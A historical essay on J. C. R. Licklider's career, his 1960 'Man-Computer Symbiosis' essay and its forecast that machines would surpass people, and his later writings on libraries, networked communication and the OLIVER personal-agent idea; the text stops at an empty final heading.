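# J. C. R. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" and the prospect of machines that surpass people

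## Licklider's career and the research he funded

Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider (1915–1990) was an American psychologist who became one of the most important funders of early computer science. He first became known for his research on hearing and turned to computers in his forties. His 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis" argued that people and computers would think best as partners until machines could do most of the thinking alone. In October 1962 he became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the computing branch of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). There he funded research both on helping people work with computers and on building machines that could think on their own.

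### From hearing to digital computers

Licklider studied psychology, mathematics and physics at Washington University in St. Louis and took a doctorate at Rochester in 1942. He spent the war at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, working on radio speech that aircrews could barely understand through noise and distortion. He found that listeners still understood most of the speech when he clipped the wave so heavily that little remained except the moments at which it crossed zero. Fano (1998), an MIT engineer who knew him for forty years, treats this as one of Licklider's main scientific results in his memoir *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*.

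After the war he joined the weekly circle of forty or fifty people around the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose "cybernetics" was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took the idea of autocorrelation from Wiener. Autocorrelation multiplies a signal by a delayed copy of itself and averages the product, and the delays that give a high average reveal the period at which the signal repeats. Licklider noticed that nerves could perform rough versions of delay, multiplication and averaging, and in 1951 he built a theory of pitch on that observation.

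A theory of this kind describes a computation, so the natural way to study it is to run that computation. Licklider first tried analog computers, in which circuits represent a model's equations. The user turns a knob and sees the effect at once, but each new model requires a new arrangement of circuits. Licklider told the historians Aspray and Norberg (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, that he filled a laboratory with such equipment and concluded that it could not do what he wanted. Fano's explanation is that the machines were too inflexible for the variety of models Licklider wanted to try.

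Licklider had digital computers nearby because of air defence research. He had moved to MIT in 1950 and joined Project Charles, a study of how to protect the United States from Soviet bombers, whose organisers, by his account, wanted twenty physicists and one psychologist. The study led to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), each of SAGE's 23 direction centres had a computer that took in reports from more than a hundred sources, mostly radars, and displayed the air situation on screens. Operators identified and tracked aircraft by selecting points on the screen with a light-sensitive gun or pen, and controllers directed fighters to intercept. The first centre opened in 1958 and the last in 1963, by which time missiles had replaced bombers as the chief threat. The system cost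 an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion.

Licklider helped to lead the laboratory's psychology group, which worked on what the operators should see, such as tracks instead of isolated blips, with colour to show which way an aircraft was heading. SAGE gave him a working example of people and a computer handling one problem together in real time, but he did not think it was a good one, because he wanted people and computers to think together. In a 1958 report to the Air Force, he complained that SAGE's designers had meant it to be largely automatic and had added operators to do the jobs the computer turned out to be unable to do.

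Wesley Clark, who designed computers at Lincoln, urged Licklider to spend a couple of hours a day at the TX-2, a new machine with a screen and light pen. In 1957 Licklider left MIT for Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a firm of acoustics consultants in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the understanding that it would buy him a digital computer. The first one was a disappointment because it took two and a half days, with errors along the way, to solve a model that his analog equipment solved thirty times a second. In 1959 BBN obtained the prototype of the PDP-1, a small transistorised computer with a display, which one person could operate from its console. Licklider later described the effect on him as "a kind of religious conversion", in an interview that Rheingold (1985) used for a popular history of computing.

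### Computing and artificial intelligence around 1960

Few people had the chance of such a conversion, because computers were normally used for batch processing. A user punched a program and data onto cards, handed them to the staff of a computer centre and collected a printout hours or days later. This kept an expensive processor busy and suited payrolls and censuses, but it was nearly useless for somebody who wanted to alter a model and watch what happened.

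Giving every user a large computer would have cost too much, but time-sharing let many people use one. The processor runs each user's work for a fraction of a second in turn, and since people type and think slowly, each can work as if no one else were using the machine. Licklider was writing about this by August 1957, in an unpublished manuscript called "The Truly SAGE System". He imagined centres for scientists and engineers, each with a large shared computer and a very extensive memory, linked by telecommunication lines. The mathematician John McCarthy made the better-known proposal at MIT in 1959. With McCarthy and a young programmer, Edward Fredkin, Licklider got a small version running on BBN's PDP-1, at first for two users and later for five. He told Aspray and Norberg that the computer was so weak that "there was nothing really to time-share", so the system was mostly a demonstration.

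Artificial intelligence was a smaller field still. The phrase came into use with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, for which the Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500. McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester had proposed the workshop on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The field had a handful of programs that manipulated symbols in tightly defined problems. The Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw, proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia*. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, first run in 1957, attacked a range of puzzles with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that are efficient but can fail. MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project started that year with a room, two programmers, a secretary, a keypunch and the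 help of some graduate students. IBM had encouraged the early work, but according to the National Research Council, an internal company report around 1960 strongly opposed broad support for artificial intelligence.

Licklider knew this group well. Minsky had attended his seminar at Harvard, and Licklider hired both Minsky and McCarthy as consultants at BBN. They disagreed mainly about priorities. Licklider recalled that the two men saw interaction with a computer as a convenient way to write AI programs. He expected it to be a considerable time before machines took over, and thought that working *with* the computer was the essential thing until then.

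### The Pentagon office

The Defense Department had created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to pursue long-range research that belonged to no single military service. In June 1961 it assigned the agency to work on command and control, which covers how commanders gather information, make decisions, and direct their forces. When ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, was looking for someone to run the work, Licklider argued that commanders could not depend on batch processing, because nobody can stop to write a program during a battle. Ruina agreed. According to Fano, Licklider took the job on condition that he could pursue his own programme, mostly in universities and apart from any specific military use.

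Licklider inherited a single contract, with the System Development Corporation (SDC) in Santa Monica, which had written much of the software for SAGE and now had one of its surplus computers, the Q-32. Speaking from memory in 1988, he put his total budget at about $14 million and SDC's share at $7 million or $9 million. He disliked seeing the Q-32 do batch work, trimmed the contract a little and pressed SDC to convert the machine to time-sharing. With the rest of the budget he hoped to support about ten laboratories. He thought a group needed at least $300,000 to achieve anything, and that one group should have well over $1 million. According to Rheingold, these sums were thirty or forty times what the researchers were used to.

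Licklider found researchers by touring laboratories and persuading able people to apply, rather than by advertising for proposals. Other military research offices then wrote the contracts, on one occasion within two weeks of the first idea. He visited MIT in mid-October 1962, and by early November he had a tentative agreement for Project MAC there, with Fano as director. He had a formal proposal by mid-January 1963. MAC was to build and use a large time-sharing system, but Licklider insisted that it also work on graphics, computer models of protein molecules and artificial intelligence. The National Research Council reports that about a third of MAC's $2.3 million a year went to AI, with few specific objectives. MAC's AI funding each year was roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

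IPTO also funded research elsewhere. Newell and Simon's work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology had relied on modest Air Force and Navy funding, and Newell later wrote that support on ARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and set up an AI laboratory there with support from IPTO, which the office increased in 1965. Licklider also went to Berkeley to ask Edward Feigenbaum to start an AI project. Early in 1963 he began to fund Douglas Engelbart's work at the Stanford Research Institute. Engelbart wanted computers to strengthen people's own ability to deal with complex problems, and until then he had worked with very little money.

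Licklider's small office funded both machines meant to reason by themselves and machines meant to help people reason. In practice the two hardly competed. Of the first nine organisations he supported in 1963, eight had some connection with time-sharing. Four received money for AI, and all four were also working on time-sharing. AI programmers needed quick access to a large computer as much as psychologists fitting curves to data did.

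He was careful about what he promised the military in return. According to the National Research Council, he asserted in 1964 that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, but his paper on the subject that year was more guarded. In it, he wrote that AI researchers happened to be working on problems basic to command and control, and that their tools promised to be useful. He recalled that most other funding agencies were afraid to support AI because they could not have defended it. He also did not require his colleagues to share his view of the future. Ivan Sutherland, whom he chose to succeed him in 1964, soon questioned the point of a semi-automated laboratory for mathematicians, writing that it would be useless if a machine could one day prove new theorems unaided.

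### The "Intergalactic Computer Network" memo

The clearest record of what Licklider thought he was assembling is a long memo dated 23 April 1963, which he dictated before catching a plane. In *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting*, Licklider (1963) addressed his contractors as "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". The distribution list included Engelbart, McCarthy, Newell, Minsky, Feigenbaum and Fano. He admitted that he could not think of a proper name for their common enterprise, but he listed "the advancement of intellectual capability (man, man-machine, or machine)" among the things they shared.

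Most of the memo concerns compatibility. Each group was writing its own languages and control programs, and Licklider wanted them to compare plans before the plans became hard to change. To show why, he imagined himself at a console at SDC with data from a listening experiment. He wants to fit curves to the data and has no good program for plotting them. He searches his own computer, then the other centres, and finds a suitable program on a disc in Berkeley. It is written in a different programming language from his own, but he manages to link the two. He tries several curves, writes the routine that nobody else seems to have, and files it under a name that others can find. Ideally, he added, the network would automatically determine whether to send the data to the program or the program to the data.

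The network he had in mind comprised at least four large computers and perhaps six or eight small ones. He did not try to build it. In an interview for History of Computer Communications' *Networking*, he explained that the name was "intentionally grandiloquent" because getting the time-sharing systems to run at all took all the office's resources. He did discuss the idea, and Lawrence Roberts, then at Lincoln Laboratory, said that conversations with Licklider and others at a conference in November 1964 had persuaded him that linking computers was the next real problem. Robert Taylor, IPTO's third director, started the project that became the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, in 1966, and brought in a reluctant Roberts to run it. Its distributed design differed from the large central systems Licklider had imagined.

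### How much was his doing

Fano judged that IPTO under Licklider carried out the research programme set out in the 1960 essay. Fano was a friend and one of the main beneficiaries, but others support the broad claim. The National Research Council concluded that in the 1960s ARPA and IPTO affected the science and technology of computing more than any other government agency. It also stressed how long the office kept to one line of research, because each director could pick the next. Taylor said he had "heartily subscribed to the Licklider vision of interactive computing". In a tribute in the biographical entry *Joseph C. R. Licklider*, he called Licklider "the most unlikely 'great man' you could ever encounter" and described him as gentle, curious and fondest of jokes at his own expense.

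Licklider claimed less credit for himself. He told Aspray and Norberg that two years was too short to start and finish anything significant, so he had funded work already under way. The Navy had supported MIT's first time-sharing system before he arrived, and SDC already had a hundred or more programmers. He took credit for finding good people, helping them become a community, and above all choosing Sutherland. His division of the credit seems about right, although it understates how much his funding increased the speed and size of the work.

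Several leading figures in computing attacked Licklider's support for online use as a waste of machines and public funds. Fano's reply is that industry could always build more computers, whereas creative people were scarce, and falling prices soon settled that argument in Licklider's favour. Wesley Clark's objection was harder to dismiss, because Clark believed in interactive computing as firmly as Licklider did. In 1960 he had opposed time-sharing on an MIT planning committee, arguing that a shared machine could not support intensive use of a display. Sketchpad, the most admired interactive program of the period, supports his argument. It let a user draw on a screen with a light pen, and Sutherland wrote it on Clark's TX-2, which he and Roberts had on alternate nights.

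The same choice also hindered Engelbart's work. He had proposed to build an interactive workstation around a local computer, but Licklider asked him to connect a display to the Q-32 in Santa Monica instead, under a time-sharing system that SDC had yet to finish. Engelbart recalled the first year as very unproductive for his project. The economic case for sharing was also weakest in the military systems that justified the budget. Licklider knew this, having observed in a 1962 paper with Clark that cost mattered less in systems such as SAGE. Besides saving money, sharing offered a common store of programs and data, which the session he imagined in the 1963 memo depends on.

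After a spell at IBM, Licklider returned to MIT in 1966, and he directed Project MAC from 1968 to 1970. Fano reports that Licklider was disappointed by how little progress he found in visual displays and in software that would let a researcher build and explore a model without programming it from scratch. Both were essential to his partnership of people and computers. He formed a group to write the software, and wrote a good part of its library of some 2,000 modules himself. The software project appears to have ended in 1974, when he went back to direct IPTO for a year. He was unhappier there this time, under tighter budgets and new demands that he justify each expense. He never published an overall account of the software project.

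## The 1960 essay: partnership until machines surpass people

Licklider set out the ideas behind the IPTO programme in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), an eight-page essay published in an engineering journal two and a half years before he went to the Pentagon. He acknowledged on the first page that the Air Force had paid for most of the background work. He told Aspray and Norberg that the essay was a general statement about dividing intellectual work into a creative part, which relies on heuristics, and routine parts that a programmer could see exactly how to give to a computer. It did not come out of any particular piece of research, he said.

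### Between the tool and the thinking machine

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree, which is pollinated by only one species of insect. The insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. The dictionary definition he quoted also requires the two organisms to be dissimilar, which mattered to him as much as the dependence because each partner was to supply what the other lacked. Many machines had human operators in 1960, but he thought no person and computer yet worked together in this way.

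Licklider placed symbiosis between two other ways of combining people and machines. J. D. North, of the British firm Boulton Paul Aircraft, had written in 1954 about "mechanically extended man". In such a system, the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard for judging the result, while the machinery extends an arm or an eye, as a crane or a telescope does. Licklider thought that automation had recently reversed this arrangement. The operators who remained in systems such as SAGE were there "more to help than to be helped", and he did not count that as symbiosis either.

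Licklider also distinguished symbiosis from artificial intelligence, which he judged generously. Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704 proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar mistakes. Licklider cited a dozen other papers on programs that solved problems, played chess or recognised patterns, and he thought Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver might help extend such work beyond its narrow domains. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", because machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions that people considered its own. The comparison with the fig tree does not cover this possibility, since the tree and the insect go on needing each other, whereas Licklider expected machines to stop needing people.

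### Formulating problems and keeping up with events

A programmer in 1960 had to foresee every alternative that a computation might meet. If an unforeseen one came up, the run stopped until somebody extended the program. Licklider granted that this was good mental discipline, and that a user who could think a problem through in advance had no need of symbiosis. But some problems are so hard to plan that guided trial and error would be quicker, with the computer exposing flaws in the user's reasoning. Other problems cannot even be stated without a computer's help. A researcher with a pile of measurements may not know which variables matter until he has plotted a few, reconsidered and plotted more. One of Licklider's two main aims was to bring the computer into this formulative thinking, which means working out what the question is.

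His other aim was to use computers in thinking that has to keep pace with events. He asked the reader to imagine directing a battle by the usual methods. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The commander receives a twenty-foot sheet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation, and by then the battle is over.

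The computer runs for less than six minutes of that schedule. A machine a hundred times faster would save the commander almost no time, because nearly all the delay comes from getting the problem into the machine and the answer out. Licklider therefore asked for much tighter coupling between person and computer, so that a person could think with a machine as he would with a colleague whose abilities complemented his own.

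### The 85 per cent

Licklider accepted that he had to justify his assumption that help with routine operations would make a real difference to thinking. He looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific work, like those that industrial engineers made of factory jobs, but found nothing comparable. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he himself, as "one moderately technical person", did during working hours. He soon found that his main activity was keeping records. A complete study would have had to include records of the record-keeping, so he settled for a rougher one.

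Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the relationships as soon as the graphs were finished. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech at different ratios of speech to noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable. He then needed only a few seconds to find out what he wanted to know.

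Licklider gave Aspray and Norberg another example. Jerry Elkind, a graduate student he supervised, had plotted experimental results on a hundred or so sheets of graph paper, too many to take in at once. They marked each data point with a heavy blob, laid the sheets on the floor of an MIT building and looked down from a mezzanine, and the pattern was obvious. The lost time troubled Licklider, and so did the fact that he had been choosing his problems, to an "embarrassingly great extent", by whether he could manage the clerical work.

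Licklider did not calculate how much time a computer might save him, but his figure allows a simple illustration. Suppose that a computer does the preparation *s* times faster, and that the person does the remaining 15 per cent at the old pace. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/*s*)

If preparation becomes 10 times faster (*s* = 10), a 100-hour job takes 23.5 hours, with 8.5 for preparation and 15 for thinking, so the work goes about 4.3 times faster. If *s* is 100, it goes 6.3 times faster. Even if preparation took no time, the 15 hours of thinking would remain, so the work could never go more than 6.7 times faster. Thinking already takes almost two-thirds of the working time when *s* is 10, so any large further gain has to come from speeding up the thinking or giving some of it to a machine.

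Licklider hoped for gains of about this size. He told Aspray and Norberg that he had expected interactive computing to double or triple productivity, or perhaps multiply it by four or ten. A tenfold gain would be possible only if preparation took up at least 90 per cent of the time, which is higher than his figure.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the share of time spent on preparation, a figure that comes only from Licklider's account of his own work over one spring and summer. If preparation had taken 60 per cent of his time, a computer could have made him at most 2.5 times as fast. He said that the sample was inadequate, and that he hoped he was not typical but feared he was. But the formula assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same work. It leaves out the problems Licklider had avoided because the plotting and calculating would have taken too long, and these may have mattered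 more to him than the hours saved.

It is also unclear what should count as clerical. Schirvar (2023), in *Machinery for managers*, points out that Licklider had a practical motive, exhaustion from paperwork, and connects his distinction between clerical and intellectual work with revolutionary France. There, Gaspard de Prony applied Adam Smith's division of labour to large calculations, and people who had regarded calculation as an intelligent skill came to regard it as mindless. Licklider's list of "clerical or mechanical" activities includes working out the logical consequences of a set of assumptions, which a mathematician might well call thinking. Somebody also had to understand six definitions of a ratio before converting one into another. If some of the 85 per cent was thinking, a machine that took it over would be doing part of the intellectual work from the start.

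### Who does what

Licklider divided the labour between people and computers by comparing their abilities. People, he wrote, are "noisy, narrow-band devices", but their nervous systems have many channels active at once, and they can change their plans when they learn something new. Computers were fast and accurate, but they performed only one or a few elementary operations at a time and could not depart from their programs.

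People would therefore set the goals, supply the motivation, ask the questions and propose the hypotheses. They would remember, for example, that somebody did relevant work in about 1947, and have an idea which journal might have printed it. Their contributions would be approximate and fallible but would guide the work, and they would judge what the computer produced. People would also deal with very unlikely events. Each is improbable, but there are too many possible ones for a designer to neglect them all or for a programmer to provide for every one.

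The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and plot graphs in whatever way the user asked. Where the data supported formal statistics, it would also make elementary evaluations of proposed courses of action. It would do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as it usefully could, but with "a clearly secondary status". Licklider did not expect the division of labour between person and computer to stay sharp. If both came up with relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested the action the person already favoured, it would be hard to say which had made the decision.

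In the essay's opening summary, Licklider stated without qualification that people will set the goals, but in the body he wrote that they will do so "of course, at least in the early years". He gave people this role because computers in 1960 could not set goals, and he offered no argument that people ought to keep it. He also warned that it was hazardous to generalise about what computers could do, because their capabilities were increasing almost daily. On his reasoning, the division of labour should change as the machines improve.

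### Courses and goals

Little of the equipment for such a partnership existed. Licklider relied on time-sharing to spread the cost. He again imagined linked computer centres, which he now called "thinking centers", and expected them to also do the work of libraries in ten or fifteen years. He thought that storing the technical literature would take billions of bits and cost billions of dollars, and he expected printed books to remain in use.

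Licklider favoured the "trie", devised by his BBN colleague Edward Fredkin, for finding things in memory. The computer follows a branching path one letter at a time, so words that begin alike share the first part of the path. A user who looks for "Egan, J. P." without success can go back a step or two and find "Egan, James".

Licklider thought that displays and controls were the least advanced part of the technology. He wanted a desk surface on which both person and computer could write and draw, a large wall display for teams, and speech recognition for commanders and company presidents, who he thought could not leave their work to learn to type. Tavosanis (2017) observes in *Libraries, Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence* that none of these closely resembles the personal computers that spread from the late 1970s.

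Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle, and his reason applies well beyond the technology of 1960. Instructions to a computer specify each step and the order of the steps, while instructions to a person usually specify a goal, give or imply a reason for doing the job, and supply a criterion for knowing when it is finished.

Licklider gave the example of a journey from Boston to Los Angeles. Hardly anyone would set out with a detailed route. Borrowing from Norbert Wiener, he wrote that travellers keep trying to reduce "the amount by which they are not yet in the smog". Because they repeatedly compare their position with their destination and adjust, they can cope with an unexpected road closure that would stop a computer following a fixed course.

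Licklider saw two ways to make it easier to instruct computers by stating goals. The first was to write programs that find their own procedures. A "hill-climbing" program, for example, makes small changes to its current solution and keeps those that bring it closer to the goal. Licklider wrote that researchers had so far produced only demonstrations in principle, but that the implications were far-reaching. The second was to give the user a language of ready-made routines that he could call by name and string together as he went along, like words in a sentence. This was simpler and would probably work sooner, but researchers had neglected it because existing computers could not make good use of such a language.

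These two methods give the user very different jobs. A user who strings routines together chooses every step and sees each result before choosing the next. With a program that finds its own procedure, the user states a goal and judges the outcome, so the quality of the work depends on how well the goal expresses what the user wants. A human assistant usually fills in what an instruction leaves out, but Licklider did not discuss what a machine might do with a badly stated goal, a problem Wiener warned about in the same year. Licklider presented both methods as contributions to symbiosis, although a program that finds its own procedure, if it worked well enough, would need much less help from a person.

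### Five years to build, fifteen to use

Licklider expected the partnership to last for "a fairly long interim", during which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. To estimate how long, he cited a study group, which he did not name, that had examined future research for the Air Force. The group thought machines alone would not be able to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. According to the biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, he took part in summer studies. The Air Force held one at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1957 and 1958, and the estimate may have come from there.

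Licklider divided the twenty years remaining until 1980 into five to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". If development finished in 1965, the period of use might end between 1975 and 2465. He thought those years, however many there were, should be intellectually the most creative and exciting in human history.

Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, calls this range "breathtaking uncertainty" and compares it with other predictions of the time. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which also gives 1980. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" by the end of the century. Licklider started from roughly the same date as Simon but refused to rely on it. That was sensible if *Licklider 1960*, a 2024 commentary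 on Andrej Karpathy's website, is right that "20 years away" tends to mean the forecaster has no idea.

Licklider's practical case does not depend on when machines surpass people. If five years of development led to ten years of use, each year of work would bring two years of benefit, and if the period of use lasted 500 years, each would bring a hundred. The effort would be wasted only if machines could think on their own within about five years, and even Simon did not expect that. The argument's great strength is that a reader could believe the AI enthusiasts or dismiss them and still want interactive computers.

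Licklider was less careful in the forecast itself, where he treated two different events as one. The study group estimated when machines alone would do *much* thinking of military significance. The partnership ends only when people no longer add anything useful, which could be much later.

He also took the length of the interim as given, although his own discussion of speech recognition suggests that the partnership could shorten it. He reported that two or three years earlier, machines had seemed ten or fifteen years away from recognising sizeable vocabularies. By 1960 the estimate was perhaps five years, partly because researchers were using computers to speed up the work. If computers also sped up research on artificial intelligence, machines would surpass people sooner.

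### Did he mean it?

Licklider wrote that it seems "worthwhile to avoid argument with (other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" by conceding that machines alone will dominate thinking in the distant future. This can be read as a polite way to keep a quarrel over whether machines would ever think from getting in the way of support for interactive computing. Grudin leans towards this reading, describing Licklider as a psychologist who "was not convinced" by the AI vision and who pointed out that interactive computing would be useful in the meantime. Rheingold similarly found him more concerned with what computers could do for people in the short term.

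There is better evidence that he meant it. The word "other" puts Licklider himself among the enthusiasts. Before conceding this, he had said in his own voice that machines might well outdo the brain, and had given examples of programs that already rivalled people in restricted areas. The phrase "at least in the early years" comes later, in a passage on the division of labour where he had no argument to avoid. What he told Aspray and Norberg about expecting machines to take over eventually also supports this. He was looking back 28 years, but by then he had nothing to gain from flattering AI researchers.

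Licklider probably did expect machines to surpass people, had no firm view of when, and found it convenient to say so early and move on. He is unlikely to have held strongly to 1980, since he also called the event distant. The concession did not commit him to excluding AI from his partnership, which included pattern-matching and programs that find their own procedures. The common account of the essay as an alternative to AI, which Schirvar attributes to historians and practitioners of human-computer interaction, is therefore only partly right.

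Licklider foresaw machines that would outdo people, but he neither warned of any danger from them nor argued that they would be safe. He left open who would direct such machines, what goals they would have after the early years, and what people would do once they were no longer needed for the main intellectual advances. He did write that it would be dangerous for a military commander to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision, and he thought this would probably create a real need for computers that could talk and listen.

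## Later writings: libraries, networks, personal agents and government

The 1960 essay is about one researcher at one machine. Over the next two decades Licklider extended its idea of human-computer partnership to libraries, to groups working through a network and to programs that act for their users. By the late 1970s he was writing about who would control the computers a whole society relied on, a question the essay had not raised.

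### From the console to the library

In *On-line man-computer communication*, Licklider and Clark (1962) reported to a conference in San Francisco on experiments then under way. (The co-author was Welden Clark, not the Wesley Clark who designed the TX-2.) They judged that people and computers still needed much development before they could work together on formulative thinking. They described programs for teaching and learning, for planning and design, and for making a computer's internal processes visible. According to History of Information's *Licklider & Clark Publish "Online Man-Computer Communication" Calling for Graphic Displays*, they called for time-sharing, graphic displays and a better graphical interface. Licklider had asked for much the same equipment in his 1960 essay, but the range of users now included pupils and planners, who need different help from an experimenter who knows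 his subject and wants his graphs plotted.

The Council on Library Resources, which the Ford Foundation had set up in 1956, chose Licklider to lead a study of future libraries. Fano reports that the study began in November 1961 and was meant to last five years. It lasted two, because Licklider left for the Pentagon. The council thought his final report deserved a wider readership, and MIT Press published it in 1965 as *Libraries of the Future*. *Procognitive Systems* (Smith, 2015), a paper for the book's fiftieth anniversary, discusses the part the council's president, Verner Clapp, played in funding the study.

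Licklider limited the study to documents that a computer could store without loss of value, and estimated the size of that literature. He then analysed how people acquire, organise and use knowledge, and proposed "procognitive systems" to help them do it. Users would control how such a system searched the documents.

Helping people use knowledge is a more ambitious aim than improving a catalogue. A catalogue could have helped Licklider find the six speech experiments he once compared, but a system that helped people use knowledge would also have to help them reconcile the measurements.

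He later applied the same thinking to software. Each module in the modelling library he built at MIT was to have a description so that other people could search for it. Users would add their own modules until the library held the work of the whole community.

### Communication as cooperative modelling

Robert Taylor was running IPTO when he and Licklider wrote their best-known joint article, *The Computer as a Communication Device*. Licklider and Taylor (1968) predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. Their prediction rests on an unusual definition of communication. They did not count two tape recorders playing to each other and recording each other as communicating, because the recorders do nothing with what they receive.

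Licklider and Taylor started from mental models, the pictures people carry in their heads of how a situation works. These models are rich and flexible, but they can't be held fixed for study or made to repeat a run, and only their owners can inspect them. A mental model also "serves its owner's hopes more faithfully than it serves reason". People who need to agree therefore have to show each other their models, perhaps as a diagram or an outline, and change them together. They called this "cooperative modeling" and used it as their definition of communication.

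Two people's models are harder to reconcile when they differ in structure than when they differ only in a value. Suppose two engineers agree that testing follows design, but one expects it to start in March and the other in June. Their models have the same structure, so a short conversation can settle the date. But if one of them believes that nobody can finish the design until testing has begun, at least one has to rebuild his model of the project. Licklider and Taylor thought the easier case was much more common, and connected the harder one with insight and new hypotheses.

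They also conjectured that telephone conferences work so badly because callers lack a shared model they can point to and alter, more than because they can't see one another's faces.

Their main evidence was a project review that Douglas Engelbart had held at the Stanford Research Institute. The participants sat around six television monitors, which displayed text from a computer elsewhere in the building. Each speaker had stored an outline of his talk and could call up the files behind it, so he could show the detail when asked about a fact and the broader outline when asked about relevance. Anyone could use a nearby "mouse" to move a pointer that everybody saw.

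Licklider and Taylor thought the group had done in two days what might normally have taken a week. They did not compare it with an ordinary meeting on the same material, and neither was neutral, since Licklider had begun IPTO's support for Engelbart and Taylor now ran the office. The meeting also could not test their conjecture about the telephone. Everyone was in the same room and could see both the outlines and the other people, so nobody found out how well the outlines would have worked alone. Licklider and Taylor still wrote that the participants could have been thousands of miles apart.

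They needed this claim for their larger argument about scattered talent. They argued that only a few people can contribute much to any hard problem, and that bringing those few into one organisation causes trouble, because creative people are often poor team players and there are not enough top jobs. If they stay apart, each builds an empire, and it can "take a year to do a week's communicating". A network would let them work on shared models from where they were. ARPA was planning one with 14 computers, the future Arpanet. Beside each large computer, a small "message processor" would route messages and correct errors. These processors would all be alike, which would make it easier for very different large computers to work together.

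### Who could afford it

Licklider and Taylor also estimated that an hour of communication would cost just under $11: $1 for the console, $5 for a share of the processor, 70 cents for storage, $3 for transmission and $1 for software. They assumed that each user would use the console and personal files for 160 hours a month. If the monthly cost of the console and storage were spread over only 40 hours of communication, those two items would cost four times as much per hour and the total would rise to about $16.

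A day trip from Boston to Washington cost the same. The traveller spent $64 on fares and four hours travelling. With travel time valued at $16 an hour, the trip cost $128 for eight hours of work, or $16 an hour. The authors expected processing and storage costs to halve at least every two years, so the $5 for the processor would fall to less than 65 cents after six years. Transmission costs were falling much more slowly, and they feared that these would become the largest expense and hold back the whole development.

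They expected people on line to be happier, because common interests, more than "accidents of proximity", would bring them together. Everyone "who can afford a console" would have the chance to find a calling. The effect on society would depend mainly on whether being on line was a privilege or a right. If only a favoured group had access, the network might widen existing gaps in intellectual opportunity.

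Licklider and Taylor hoped that the network would transform education, but proposed no way of making access a right. The article ends with a joke that unemployment will disappear because adapting the network's software to each new generation of computers will keep everyone in the world busy debugging.

### OLIVER

Licklider and Robert Taylor expected much of a person's contact with the on-line community to pass through a program called an OLIVER, short for "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder". It would run in the network and act for its owner. The name honoured the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge, whom they credited with the idea. They imagined the reader objecting that this was just a secretary, and replied that secretaries would have OLIVERs too.

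On command, an OLIVER would take notes on what its owner did, read and bought, and where he bought it. It would store information about who his friends and acquaintances were, whom he admired, whose requests he put first and who could see which of his files. It would also store his employer's rules on confidential information and the government's rules on secrets. Some of the program would be common to many people's OLIVERs, while other parts would be made for one owner or would develop as the program learned from serving him.

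An OLIVER would handle many minor matters without being asked and act as a buffer between its owner and "the demanding world". Licklider and Taylor gave no worked example, but one can be constructed from their list. If a colleague asked for a file, the OLIVER would check how its owner regards the colleague, whether the colleague has permission to see the file and whether the employer's rules allow its release. It would then send the file, refuse the request or pass it on to its owner. In the first two cases, the owner might never hear about the request.

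In the division of labour Licklider proposed in 1960, a person judged what the computer produced. An OLIVER is useful largely because its owner does not have to check its work, but this also makes its errors hard to catch. If it turns away somebody the owner would have wanted to see, he may never find out, so the program may get no complaint to learn from. Licklider and Taylor did not discuss how an owner would discover or correct such mistakes.

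Licklider and Taylor also did not explain what an OLIVER, which stores both its owner's wishes and the employer's rules, should do when the two conflict, or how two OLIVERs should settle a disagreement between their owners. Whoever wrote the shared parts of the program would also influence many decisions at once. The omission is surprising, because the same article describes international crises in which each side has to work out what its opponent is up to.

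The article deals with privacy between users. Each person would have complete control over his own files, and could let others read a file without changing it, or run a program without reading it. But these controls give a user little protection against a fault in his own OLIVER, which needs access to his affairs to manage them.

Personal AI agents in 2026 can do much of what Licklider and Taylor described. They can read a user's mail and files, remember preferences and carry out errands requested in ordinary language. Most depend on a model owned by a company that sets many of the agent's rules and has its own commercial interests, so whom an agent serves is now a practical question.

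Licklider and Taylor expected programs to be supplementary to a person's abilities "rather than competitive". They did not repeat the 1960 prediction that machines would eventually outdo people, perhaps because their cost estimates covered only the next six years.

### "Computers and Government"

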